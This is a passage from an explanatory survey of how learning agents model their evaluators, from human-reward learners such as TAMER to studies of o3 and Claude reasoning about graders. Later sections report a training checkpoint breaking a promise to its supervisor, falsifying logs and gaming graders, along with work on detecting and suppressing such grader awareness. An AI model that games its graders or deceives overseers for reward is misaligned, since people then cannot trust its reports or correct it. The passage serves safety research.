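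If the robot instead works in many warehouses, where the camera can hang in 20 places, the box can stand in 50, and the parcel can go in any of 10 places on the shelf, there are 10,000 combinations. A network with enough capacity and data could memorise which of them produce a 0 and reach a loss of zero. A network that learned a general representation of what the camera can see would reach the same loss, so it would predict no better than one that had memorised every combination.

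It needs much less data, however. A model with this notion checks whether the box lies on the line from the camera to the parcel, which also works for combinations that never occurred in training. A model that has memorised the old combinations can only predict 90% for a new one. If half of next month's deliveries involve new combinations, with views blocked as often as before, the memorising model will lose about 0.23 bits per delivery on average, and the model with the general notion will lose none.

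Varied data therefore favour a real model of the evaluator, provided that the robot can see where the camera and the box are. This model is still purely geometrical and doesn't include the fact that somebody installed the camera to check on deliveries.

### Predicting a human trainer's reward

People are more complicated evaluators than cameras, and researchers have studied how they give rewards since well before MuZero. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, an agent that learns to predict a person's reward and acts on the prediction. A trainer watches the agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. From these signals, the agent learns a function $\hat{H}(s,a)$ that estimates the trainer's reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. It then takes the action with the highest estimate:

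$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat{H}(s,a')$$

In TAMER, the trainer's reward directly labels an action as good or bad, because Knox and Stone assume that an attentive trainer has already considered the action's long-term effects. TAMER therefore does not add up future rewards, unlike MuZero's search. When the trainer gives no reward, TAMER leaves its estimates unchanged, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

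The researchers did build one fact about the evaluator into the agent, which is that people take time to react. In a task with an underpowered car on a hill, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, too fast for anyone to judge each action before the next. The researchers assumed that people need at least 0.2 seconds to react, and spread the credit for each key press over the actions from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. Without such a correction, an agent would systematically link rewards to the wrong actions.

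Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris, and by the third game it cleared about 66 lines per game on average. One earlier method cleared 5 lines in the third game and peaked at 50 after 120 games. The developers of that method had rejected another version that cleared about 42 lines in the third game, because it got worse by the fifth and never recovered. Methods that search directly for a good policy eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but needed thousands of games. On the hill task, TAMER learned faster than a standard algorithm trained on the task's own reward, although a version of that algorithm tuned for longer training caught up after about five episodes.

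Predicting human reward is a practical way to learn quickly, but TAMER's success isn't evidence that $\hat{H}$ represents the trainer. Its inputs describe only the Tetris board and the possible placements of the next piece, so it can learn which placements people like but has no information about the person. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so the correct $H$ would change over time. They did not test this, but they chose a learning method that could follow gradual changes.

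### What a trainer's silence means

TAMER learns nothing when the trainer gives no feedback. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, argue that a lack of feedback can be as informative as a reward if the agent knows the trainer's habits. Many dog trainers give treats for correct behaviour and rarely punish, so a dog that gets no treat has probably done something wrong. If a trainer only punishes, a dog that gets no feedback has probably done something right.

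Their model describes a trainer with three numbers. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent with probability $\mu_+$ after an action that seems correct, and stays silent with probability $\mu_-$ after one that seems wrong. The chance of silence is then

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{correct}) = (1-\epsilon)\mu_+ + \epsilon\mu_-$$
$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{wrong}) = \epsilon\mu_+ + (1-\epsilon)\mu_-$$

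If a trainer mostly rewards, with $\mu_+ = 0.1$, $\mu_- = 0.9$ and ε = 0.05, silence follows 14% of correct actions and 86% of wrong ones. If the agent initially thought its action was equally likely to be right or wrong, silence lowers the probability that it was right to 14%. For a trainer who mostly punishes, with the two μ values exchanged, silence raises that probability to 86%. If $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are equal, silence gives no information about whether the action was right.

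Loftin and colleagues built two learners on this model. SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning) assumes fixed values for the trainer's strategy and calculates which behaviour the trainer is most likely teaching. I-SABL also infers the strategy. Once clear rewards and punishments have established the correct action in some situations, I-SABL can check how often the trainer stays silent there and use that frequency to interpret silence elsewhere.

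In two online studies, volunteers taught a cartoon dog to run towards rats that approached from different sides. The volunteers mostly rewarded in 125 sessions, used both reward and punishment in 93, mostly punished in 6 and did little of either in 3. Some of them were dog trainers, which probably made the reward-focused strategy more common. A separate group of paid online workers used both reward and punishment in most sessions.

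The second volunteer study compared I-SABL with SABL, which assumed $\mu_+ = \mu_-$ and therefore ignored silence. SABL learned the whole task in 23% of sessions, while I-SABL did so in 50% and needed significantly fewer actions. Only 26 people in this study finished training at least one dog, but the comparison is informative because the learners differed mainly in whether they inferred the trainer's strategy. SABL had earlier beaten two simple learners that treat feedback as a number to maximise, but that result is weaker evidence about strategies because those learners differed from SABL in several ways.

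Loftin and colleagues also ran simulations with trainers that followed the model exactly. An agent in a grid world had to work out which of 192 possible behaviours the trainer wanted. These are the average numbers of steps it took:

| Trainer's strategy | Learner infers the strategy | Learner starts with the correct strategy | Learner ignores silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and punishes | 44 | 47 | 47 |
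| Mostly rewards | 69 | 65 | 153 |
| Mostly punishes | 76 | 51 | 191 |

A wrong model of the evaluator can be much worse than no model. Learners that assumed that the trainer mainly punished when the trainer mostly rewarded, or the reverse, failed to find the right behaviour in most runs.

Representing the trainer's strategy would also help an ordinary reward predictor. A robot that works with many trainers can better predict whether a correct delivery will earn praise or silence if it represents which kind of trainer it has today. Early feedback could reveal this, as the first parcel revealed the day's rule in the red and blue warehouse. But the prediction loss only requires the model to predict silence at the right times. Loftin and colleagues' learners also use the silence to infer whether the action was correct, because their objective is to find the behaviour the trainer wants.

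### The same action, a different reward

Knox and Stone were right to suspect changing standards. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without walking through green ones. The workers rated every step on a scale from −50 (a mild electric shock) to +50 (praise and treats).

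The dog's behaviour was pre-programmed. In the first two episodes, one group saw a bad dog that walked through the green squares, another saw an "alright" dog that took a detour, and a third saw a good dog that took the best route. In the third episode, every dog took the detour. People who had seen the bad dog gave the first step of that detour an average of +9.8, compared with −18.3 from those who had seen the alright dog and −10.8 from those who had seen the good one.

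These figures imply that, if the groups were of equal size, a model that received only the dog's position and action would do best by predicting the overall average of −6.4, with a mean squared error of about 650. A model that also represented the dog's earlier behaviour could predict each group's average, which would reduce the error by roughly a fifth, to about 510. The rest of the error comes from differences between people in the same group, and the model would need information about the individual trainer to reduce it.

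MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles the advantage function, which compares an action with what the learner usually does:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

$Q^{\pi}$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and following policy π afterwards. Suppose the green route is worth 0, the detour 0.6 and the best route 1. Taking the detour then has an advantage of +0.6 for the bad dog, 0 for the alright dog and −0.4 for the good dog. These signs match the feedback people gave the bad and good dogs, but they don't explain why people punished the alright dog, whose behaviour hadn't changed, at least as much as the good dog.

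Policy-dependent feedback is a problem for a planner that learns from stored experience, because the stored rewards can become outdated. MuZero keeps rewards it recorded weeks ago, including praise for actions that were an improvement then but would be criticised now. A model that cannot distinguish old records from new ones will average over them, as DreamerV2 did when the reward at T1 changed. Here, however, the agent's own past behaviour explains the change, and the agent could store that behaviour and use it as an input.

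TAMER has a related weakness. MacGlashan and colleagues first gave a robot running TAMER many rapid rewards for staying still near a ball, and later gave it a single reward for the same behaviour. The single reward was smaller than TAMER's prediction, so TAMER lowered its estimate for staying still and the robot drove off. Their algorithm, COACH, makes an action more likely after any positive feedback, so it avoided this mistake. However, the robot tests were informal, and one of the researchers did the training.

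*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people expect a learner to collect as much reward as possible (a reward-maximising model) or to treat rewards as information about whether an action was right (an action-feedback model). People trained virtual animals in two experiments, rating isolated actions in one and teaching learners over time in the other, and both experiments supported the action-feedback model. People seem to interpret punishment in a similar way when they receive it. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates the same message.

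An agent that maximises such feedback can fail at its task even when it predicts the feedback perfectly. Suppose a trainer gives the robot +1 for each step towards the shelf and −0.5 for each step back. A step forwards and a step back together earn +0.5, so a planner can repeat them forever instead of delivering the parcel. If the robot instead treats the numbers as the trainer's judgements of its steps, it concludes that going forwards is right and going back is wrong, and has no reason to alternate between them.

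A better model of the trainer would also help a planner that maximises reward. A real person would probably stop praising a robot that paced in the aisle. A model that predicted this would give pacing a lower value, because the early rewards would soon end. Here, representing the evaluator improves value prediction over many steps but hardly affects the prediction of the next reward.

### Simulating the judge

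When a model is trained to predict people's judgements, the most accurate predictor also reproduces their mistakes. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu explain why this is a problem for anyone who wants to learn the truth from an AI system. They imagine an AI system that operates the defences of a vault holding a diamond and predicts what the vault's cameras will show. A thief might steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the cameras. The system's internal state could represent the theft even though the video looks normal.

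The owners therefore train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Two different kinds of reporter would do well when trained on cases that people have labelled. A direct translator finds the relevant facts in the predictor's state and reports them. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. The two have the same loss as long as people label every training case correctly.

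Mistaken labels give the simulator a lower average loss than the direct translator. Suppose inspectors judge from the camera's images whether a parcel is on the shelf, and are wrong in 2% of cases because of the box. A direct translator that gives probability 0.99 to the truth has a loss of about 0.015 bits when the inspector is right and 6.6 bits when the inspector is wrong, for an average of about 0.15 bits. A simulator that is equally confident about the inspector's answer always has a loss of about 0.015 bits. Training would then push the network towards reporting what the inspector would say instead of the truth. Removing the mistaken labels would only make the two losses equal again, and the owners can't remove mistakes that nobody has noticed.

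One reply is that a penalty on complexity could lead training to favour the translator over the simulator, because the translator is simpler. A simulator has to contain a model of how people draw conclusions from images, while a translator only has to find a fact the predictor has already represented. Christiano and colleagues answer that this might not hold for a very capable predictor. Its internal state might describe the world in terms that have no simple relation to "diamond" or "parcel", so the translator could become more complicated as the predictor improves. The simulator would not have to grow in the same way, because people would stay the same.

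Another reply is to penalise computing time. This might favour the translator, which could reuse what the predictor has already computed, while a simulator has to work through a person's reasoning for every question. But the penalty could instead favour the simulator, because translating from an enormous and unfamiliar model could take longer than simulating one inspector. A simulator could also save time by using shortcuts, such as checking whether the image looks normal.

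These worst-case arguments show that neither penalty guarantees a truthful reporter, but not that ordinary training will usually produce a simulator. Whether a translator or a simulator is simpler or faster depends on the predictor, and for small systems like MuZero a translator might well be simpler.

Plain reward prediction has no such conflict, since its target is always the recorded judgement. The evaluator may be a person, a camera program or a language-model grader. Predicting the evaluator's mistakes can still require a model to represent the truth. In a warehouse where the robot sometimes drops parcels, the log shows +1 only if the parcel is on the shelf and the camera has a clear view, so one good way to predict the log is to represent both facts. The latent state would then include whether the parcel is on the shelf, even though the reward predictor outputs only the reward that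 the camera program would record.

### Inferring what the designer wanted

Predicting reward gives a model little reason to represent the designer's purpose, because a complete description of the rule, evaluator and channel usually screens it off. Some methods make the purpose itself the thing to infer. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function that a designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wanted. It assumes that designers choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they had in mind:

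$$P(\tilde{r} \mid r^*, D) \propto \exp\bigl(\beta\, U(r^*, \tilde{r}, D)\bigr)$$

Here $\tilde{r}$ is the written reward function, $r^*$ is the intended one, and $D$ is the environment in which the designer developed it. $U$ is the amount of intended reward that an agent would collect in $D$ by maximising $\tilde{r}$, and β measures how good designers are at choosing. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible intention:

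$$P(r^* \mid \tilde{r}, D) \propto P(\tilde{r} \mid r^*, D)\,P(r^*)$$

Suppose the engineers developed the brown-patch rule in a warehouse that contained parcels but no loose cardboard. They might have wanted parcels on the shelf, or anything brown. In that warehouse, each behaviour has the same $U$ under both intentions, so the formula leaves their probabilities unchanged. If the two intentions were equally likely at the start, they still are when the robot moves to a warehouse with cardboard. Delivering a parcel is worth 1 under both intentions, while delivering cardboard is worth 1 under one and 0 under the other, so the robot should deliver the parcel.

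Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this idea in grid worlds where the designer had considered grass and dirt but not lava. An agent that took the written reward literally could walk straight across lava when it appeared. Their agent was uncertain how bad lava was and chose routes that were acceptable under all the designer's likely intentions, and it mostly avoided the lava.

After the camera program has rewarded a few sheets of cardboard, a plain reward predictor expects +1 for the next one, and the logged reward matches. Inverse reward design would instead attribute those rewards to a rule that the engineers never meant for cardboard. It can do this because people build in assumptions that the data alone would not supply, including a list of possible intentions and a formula for how designers choose. Yu and colleagues note a similar problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers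 a reward function from an expert's behaviour. Several reward functions can explain the same behaviour, so researchers have to add assumptions to choose between them.

A method that makes wrong assumptions about how people choose can also mistake a means for an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, distinguish terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which they want as a means to something else. One common reward-learning method asks people to compare short clips of behaviour, then fits a reward function on the assumption that they prefer the clip with more reward. But someone who sees a robot turn towards the shelf in one clip and away from it in the other will probably prefer the first, although neither clip includes a delivery. The method then assigns reward to the turn itself.

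To analyse this, Marklund and colleagues assume that people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of the state in which it ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t) + V_*(s_T)$$

If people compare single steps from the same starting state, and these comparisons link all the states, the common method for learning reward from comparisons provably recovers the value $V_*$ plus a constant instead of the reward $r$, even with unlimited data. Under these assumptions, the learned function predicts people's choices perfectly, so training to lower the prediction loss cannot correct the mistake. With longer clips, the method recovers a mixture of reward and value.

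A small example shows how much harm this can do. An agent starts in an ordinary state and has a 1% chance of leaving it at each step. It then passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches the goal for a reward of 20, and returns to the start. A round takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. The agent can also stay in the intermediate state forever, which earns −1 per step and is the worst possible behaviour.

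Now suppose the learned reward function gives the intermediate state +1 because people like to see the agent there. Going round earns 21 learned reward in 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while staying put earns 1 per step, so the agent stays. Marklund and colleagues prove that in environments of this form, mixing even a small amount of value into the reward function has this effect if the goal's reward is large enough and the agent can reach the goal only rarely.

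In a 2018 study, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to cross a ladder to get a key. The learned reward function gave high reward for climbing the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung.

To distinguish the two kinds of goal, a learner would have to estimate reward and value separately, using a model of how both affect people's choices. Marklund and colleagues do not offer such a method. They warn that perfect separation may be too difficult and that their exact definition of mixing reward with value is probably too strict to hold in real settings.

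## Language models that reason about their graders

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes write at length about what their graders will probably reward. This shows what reward can do to a system with broad knowledge, but it is limited evidence about planners like MuZero. MuZero starts from random weights, while a language model is trained on text about unit tests, exam marking and reinforcement learning before it receives any reward, so it doesn't have to infer from reward alone that graders exist.

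A language model also usually has no reward predictor. Developers mostly train these models with policy-gradient methods, which change the probabilities of answers directly:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Bigl[\bigl(r(x,y) - b(x)\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Bigr]$$

Here $x$ is the task, $y$ is the model's answer (including any reasoning before it), $r$ is the grader's score, and $b$ is a baseline, such as the average score of several answers to the same task. Training makes an answer more probable if it scores above the baseline and less probable if it scores below. Some versions train a value predictor to supply $b$, but the formula doesn't require the language model itself to predict $r$.

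This kind of training can still favour a representation of the grader. Suppose the grader rewards short code on half the tasks and heavily commented code on the other half, and each task's wording indicates which. A model that always writes short code earns an average reward of 0.5, while a model that infers which style the grader will reward earns 1. The policy gradient strengthens whatever computation led to the higher reward, regardless of whether it improved the model's predictions. That computation could be a representation of the grader or just a learned link between certain wordings and a certain style.

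### Reasoning about grading during o3's training

Models trained on hard problems write out a chain of thought before they answer, and researchers can read it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied chains of thought from successive points in the training of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They focused on a period before any safety training, when training aimed only to improve capabilities.

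Researchers looked for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario the task presents. In one environment, the model had to submit a fix for a software problem that had no solution. It reasoned about whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its answer, and whether they would detect that it had got around the requirements.

The narrower of the two main measures is the share of cases in which the model states that it is in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. This share rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment evaluations, although this stretch of training included no alignment environments. It stayed at zero on capabilities evaluations. The broader measure, which uses an automated monitor to detect any kind of metagaming, rose on both kinds of evaluation.

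Over the period of this increase, the model did not get significantly better at telling evaluation transcripts from real ones when researchers asked it to afterwards. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that training may have changed how readily the model reasons about evaluations rather than its ability to recognise them.

A model that writes more might also mention graders more often by chance. One check used an environment called Log Falsification, where the model records readings above a permitted limit and is under pressure to falsify them. The share of samples with metagaming rose steadily in this environment, while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same.

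Incentives also affected how much the model reasoned about its evaluation. In another environment, the model answered questions after learning that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment. In a second version, scoring below the same threshold would block it. Reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly over training only in the first version. The increase should have appeared in both if the model had merely picked up a habit of mentioning tests. In the second version, the model probably had no conflict to reason about, because answering correctly also kept its deployment from being blocked.

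The model searched its environment for an assumed grader more often as training went on. But the observed rate of successful reward hacking (high scores obtained by cheating) remained very low across all the training environments in this period. This low rate does not directly support Schoen and Nitishinskaya's argument that metagaming is broadly useful for earning reward, though a model could also benefit by guessing what the tests check and then doing that work properly.

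The effects of later training varied. In Log Falsification, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples at the end of capabilities training to 2.7% in the deployed model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In the version of the question-answering task where high scores blocked deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the fall in Log Falsification meant that the model had stopped reasoning about oversight or had only stopped writing that reasoning down.

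### Disagreement over the transcripts

Critics have questioned the concept of metagaming. A language model receives only text, and it often has to infer where the text came from to respond well. If a prompt describes a water-treatment plant and orders the model to pursue a single goal at any cost, a safety researcher probably wrote it. A model that points this out has made a sensible inference, and it isn't clear what it should have thought instead. On this view, the "story of the task" is something the prompt's writer has in mind, and a model can't be faulted for going beyond limits it was never shown.

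Critics also objected to one of the published transcripts, in which the model had to say whether a question was part of its developers' process for overseeing it. The model's reasoning went back and forth before it gave the wrong answer, and the critics thought this showed little more than that the question was confusing.

In reply, one of the study's authors agreed that the concept needs a better definition but defended the distinction behind it, arguing that it is worth measuring when a model given an ordinary task begins to reason about monitors and scores that the task never mentions. The disputed transcript was meant to show how hard such reasoning is to classify, and the author conceded that the original post should have made this clearer. The post does say that metagaming is not harmful in itself, and it reports that the model never adopted the openly malicious persona that some other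 models have shown after training on bad behaviour.

The objection to the concept doesn't undermine the trend, because the researchers used the same environments to compare versions of the model from different points in training. But it weakens any argument that a model must want to please graders because it often mentions them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that we can't read the reasons for the model's misaligned actions directly from its chain of thought.

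The model's vocabulary adds to the difficulty because words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" increasingly came to refer to oversight outside the task. The researchers noticed this only after extensive manual review. They also tried adjusting the model's internal activity along a direction meant to separate evaluation from deployment. The results were mixed, and in some cases pushing the activity either way removed the misaligned actions. This suggests that the researchers' distinction between evaluation and deployment doesn't match the one the model uses.

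### Implanting opposite beliefs about the grader

One way to avoid interpreting transcripts is to change the model's information about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) does this with synthetic document finetuning. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what the grader prefers.

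The researchers first describe an imaginary world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to Python programs that build lists with "comprehensions" (a compact one-line form) than to programs that use loops. A language model expands the description into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The researchers then continue training the model under test on these documents with ordinary next-word prediction. The documents state what the grader rewards but never show AI models complying, because the model under test could imitate such examples.

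Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be much easier, but a capable model might not believe the prompt, or might recognise a test and do what it thinks the testers want.

The researchers' early experiments tried to change a model's beliefs about one party at a time. They failed because the model also changed its beliefs about other parties, which Højmark and colleagues call belief transfer. For example, the researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that European law favored comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must endorse European law and switched to comprehensions. Similarly, a model that cared only about its users could copy the grader's preference because it took that preference as evidence of what users like.

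They therefore gave the model documents about two parties with opposite preferences, and trained a second copy of the model on documents with the preferences exchanged. Three idealised models would respond as follows:

| Model | Grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops | Grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the users | Loops | Comprehensions |
| Follows the grader | Comprehensions | Loops |
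| Has a fixed habit | Comprehensions | Comprehensions |

Let $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ be how often the model shows feature $f$ when the grader $G$ prefers it and the other party $D$ prefers the alternative. The basic measure is the difference between the two copies:

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

When $f$ is comprehensions, the difference is −100 points for the first model in the table, +100 for the second and zero for the third. The measure can therefore distinguish a model that responds to the grader from one that has only acquired a style that graders happened to reward.

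A plain difference has little room to grow when a model already uses one style almost always. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues therefore use log-odds. If $p_1$ is the first of the two rates above and $p_2$ the second, the gap is

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

On this scale, a change from 98% to 99% counts for much more than a change from 50% to 51%.

### Testing the method on known targets

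To validate the method, the researchers needed models whose targets they already knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. They then implanted opposing preferences about comprehensions, quotation marks and error handling, and tested each version on four sets of coding tasks.

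On short Python problems, the method identified the right target every time. For example, the version trained to please the grader used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader preferred them and users preferred loops than when those preferences were swapped. The method was also mostly correct on the other tasks, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets.

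Højmark and colleagues attribute this exception to the model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and the training to please users had worked least well. They also found that this training moved the model towards the users, but not far enough. Their explanation is plausible, but it makes a single positive gap harder to interpret, so a change in the gap from one version of a model to another is safer evidence.

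### Early and late in o3's training

To measure such a change in their main experiment, Højmark and colleagues took four checkpoints, or saved versions, from o3's capabilities training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint on different sets of documents and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

Averaged over all the tasks, the influence of the grader's preferences increased from the early checkpoint to the late one, whether the opposing party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the grader was not one of the two parties, the gaps changed comparatively little. This pattern counts against the idea that later checkpoints simply respond more strongly to anything they read in the documents. Among the four original task sets, the increase was clear on short Python problems and a task about breaking promises, but smaller and less certain on the other two.

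The promise task also allowed a test with more at stake than coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain file-editing tool, but needed that tool to finish its work. In one condition, the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other condition reversed the two. This is how often each checkpoint broke its promise:

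| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

For the early checkpoint, the odds of a broken promise were roughly twice as high in the first condition as in the second (a log-odds gap of about 0.7). For the late checkpoint, they were almost 70 times as high (a gap of about 4.2). The pattern was similar in a second task, in which the model could falsify a report.

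The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents, so the figure of 87% does not show that the documents taught it to lie. The large change came from the documents that described the grader as rewarding honesty. Both conditions made the early checkpoint much more honest, probably because all the documents discuss honesty and so bring it to the model's attention. The difference between conditions is therefore more informative than either percentage alone.

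Someone reading only the models' explicit reasoning would have missed much of this change. On the researchers' targeted tests for reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader's wishes in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Each rate was nearly the same for both checkpoints, although the experiments with implanted beliefs showed a large difference between early and late training.

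Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. On short Python problems, the average shift towards the grader's preference for comprehensions or loops was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. Training the models to exploit one kind of test made them more responsive to grader preferences unrelated to cheating, though the effect was much larger for gpt-oss-120b.

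Most of these results come from coding environments, and the researchers limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. They concluded that neither better absorption of documents nor longer reasoning in later checkpoints explained the increase. They could not rule out that an unnoticed feature of the documents favours one party. In some environments the models rarely recalled the implanted information, so a small gap there doesn't prove that a model ignores its grader. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

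### Grader awareness in Claude's activations

Implanting beliefs in models shows how information about the grader affects their behaviour, but not where that information is inside the network. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has looked for it in the models' activations, the internal numbers a network computes as it processes text.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 gives examples of explicit reasoning about graders. An early training version was asked to add a post to a scheduling tool, with no indication that the task would be graded, and its written reasoning listed what "the grader" would check. In another case, a user asked for a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed. Instead of asking the user about the date, the model speculated that the grader's clock might show an earlier one. Anthropic found no clear instances of such explicit reasoning in the final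 model.

To find grader awareness that the model did not put in writing, Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of training episodes and recorded activations at fifty random points in each. A natural language autoencoder turned the activations into short descriptions, and a Claude-based classifier judged whether each description referred to a grader. In around 5% of the episodes, the descriptions showed signs of grader awareness even though the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. A second classifier looked for "exploitative" awareness, where the model seemed to adapt its behaviour to game the grader, and flagged 0.5% of all episodes, including episodes whose prompts mentioned grading.

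These numbers are rough. The tool can produce descriptions that don't match anything in the network, and Anthropic says it does not trust the method to give precise rates. The true rate could also be higher, since the researchers checked only a small fraction of each episode. Because a Claude model judged the descriptions of another Claude model's activations, their agreement may partly reflect shared assumptions.

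Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two products built on the same model, divides coding environments by how easily a model could exploit their graders. Grader awareness was considerably more common in the high-risk group, and the exploitative kind occurred almost only there. Grader awareness also increased over training, mainly in that group. A monitor that read only the chain of thought showed an increase too, but flagged far fewer episodes.

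As a check, the researchers recorded the activations for a plain sentence about an assistant writing code, and for similar sentences that added that a grader would judge the code. The difference between the two gives a direction in the network's activations that should correspond to being graded:

$$v = a(\text{writing code, will be graded}) - a(\text{writing code})$$

Activations from the high-risk environments pointed more strongly in such directions, especially in episodes where the autoencoder had also found grader awareness. A third method, sparse autoencoders, failed to measure grader awareness.

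### What happened when Anthropic suppressed it

The same directions made an experiment possible. Anthropic reduced the activations along $v$ while the model worked on tasks from the high-risk environments:

$$a' = a - \alpha v$$

The researchers kept the strength α low enough that output quality hardly suffered. They used three versions of $v$, each referring either to grading in general or to exploiting a language-model judge. For comparison, they made a meaningless direction from two sentences about a train arriving at and leaving a station.

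Suppressing grader awareness reduced the model's "behavioral reward", the reward that depends on how graders assess its conduct. The reduction was largest when suppressing the direction that referred most specifically to exploiting a judge. The model also became less likely to describe minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its good conduct, or declare that it had followed the user's instructions. The overall content of its solutions changed little, although the researchers did not measure this.

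This is the most direct evidence from language models on whether representing the evaluator has an advantage, because it shows that the trained model used something along these directions to earn reward. Experiments on Opus 4.8 can't show this, because Anthropic suppressed the model's awareness of being evaluated, not of being graded, and measured misaligned behaviour instead of training reward.

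The result still differs from a predictive advantage, which compares the best model that has some information with the best model that lacks it. Suppressing part of a trained network shows what that network relies on, but a network trained from the start without these directions might have found another way to earn the same reward. It's also uncertain what $v$ represents. One of the three sentences mentions a style that exploits a judge, so suppressing the resulting direction might remove the style as well as information about the judge.

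A further experiment by Anthropic suggests that grader awareness only partly explains the three habits. The researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use and replaced parts of the surrounding software. The habits became less common and reward fell, but measured grader awareness declined only modestly, so other features of the training prompts must also trigger the habits. Anthropic ran all these tests on a version of the model that differs in important ways from the released one.

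### Useful information and motives

A model can use information about its grader without aiming for the grader's approval. A model whose only aim is to help its user might still work out which tests will run, because the tests are evidence of what the user needs. A model could also have learned to report that it has followed instructions whenever a prompt looks like a training task, without doing so for any purpose.

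Some critics think that most of the odd behaviour of deployed models belongs to this second kind. They point out that annoying habits often continue after a user complains, as a reflex would, whereas a model pursuing approval should adapt. The habits Anthropic studied fit this description fairly well, since suppressing grader awareness changed how the model presented its work much more than how it solved the problem.

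A fixed habit can't easily explain the results with implanted beliefs, because the late o3 checkpoint changed its behaviour according to which party the documents linked with which preference. Højmark and colleagues describe reward-seeking as something a model shows on particular kinds of input, so the same model could pursue a grader's preferences in a coding task and act from habit in a chat. This would also fit the low grader awareness that Anthropic found in transcripts of real internal use.

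The experiments don't establish why a model follows the grader when it does. Højmark and colleagues use a definition that deliberately covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks it for some other end, so it leaves open whether reward has become a goal. The o3 checkpoints may also have followed the grader simply because their reinforcement learning had rewarded only capabilities, and no safety training had yet taught them to put the developers' wishes first when those conflict with what the grader rewards.

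One transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected for publication shows that a model's information about its designers' purpose can have little effect on its behavior. The late checkpoint recalled from the implanted documents that OpenAI's leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, and it concluded that the right action might be to report that it could not finish. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail. It used the editing tool after promising the supervisor that it would never do so.

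## When the data cannot separate the task from the reward channel

Unlike a language model, a planner that starts from random weights has to learn from experience alone what earns reward, and two answers may fit that experience equally well. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would consider both answers, test them, and find that the one its designers intended is false.

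### The box and the camera

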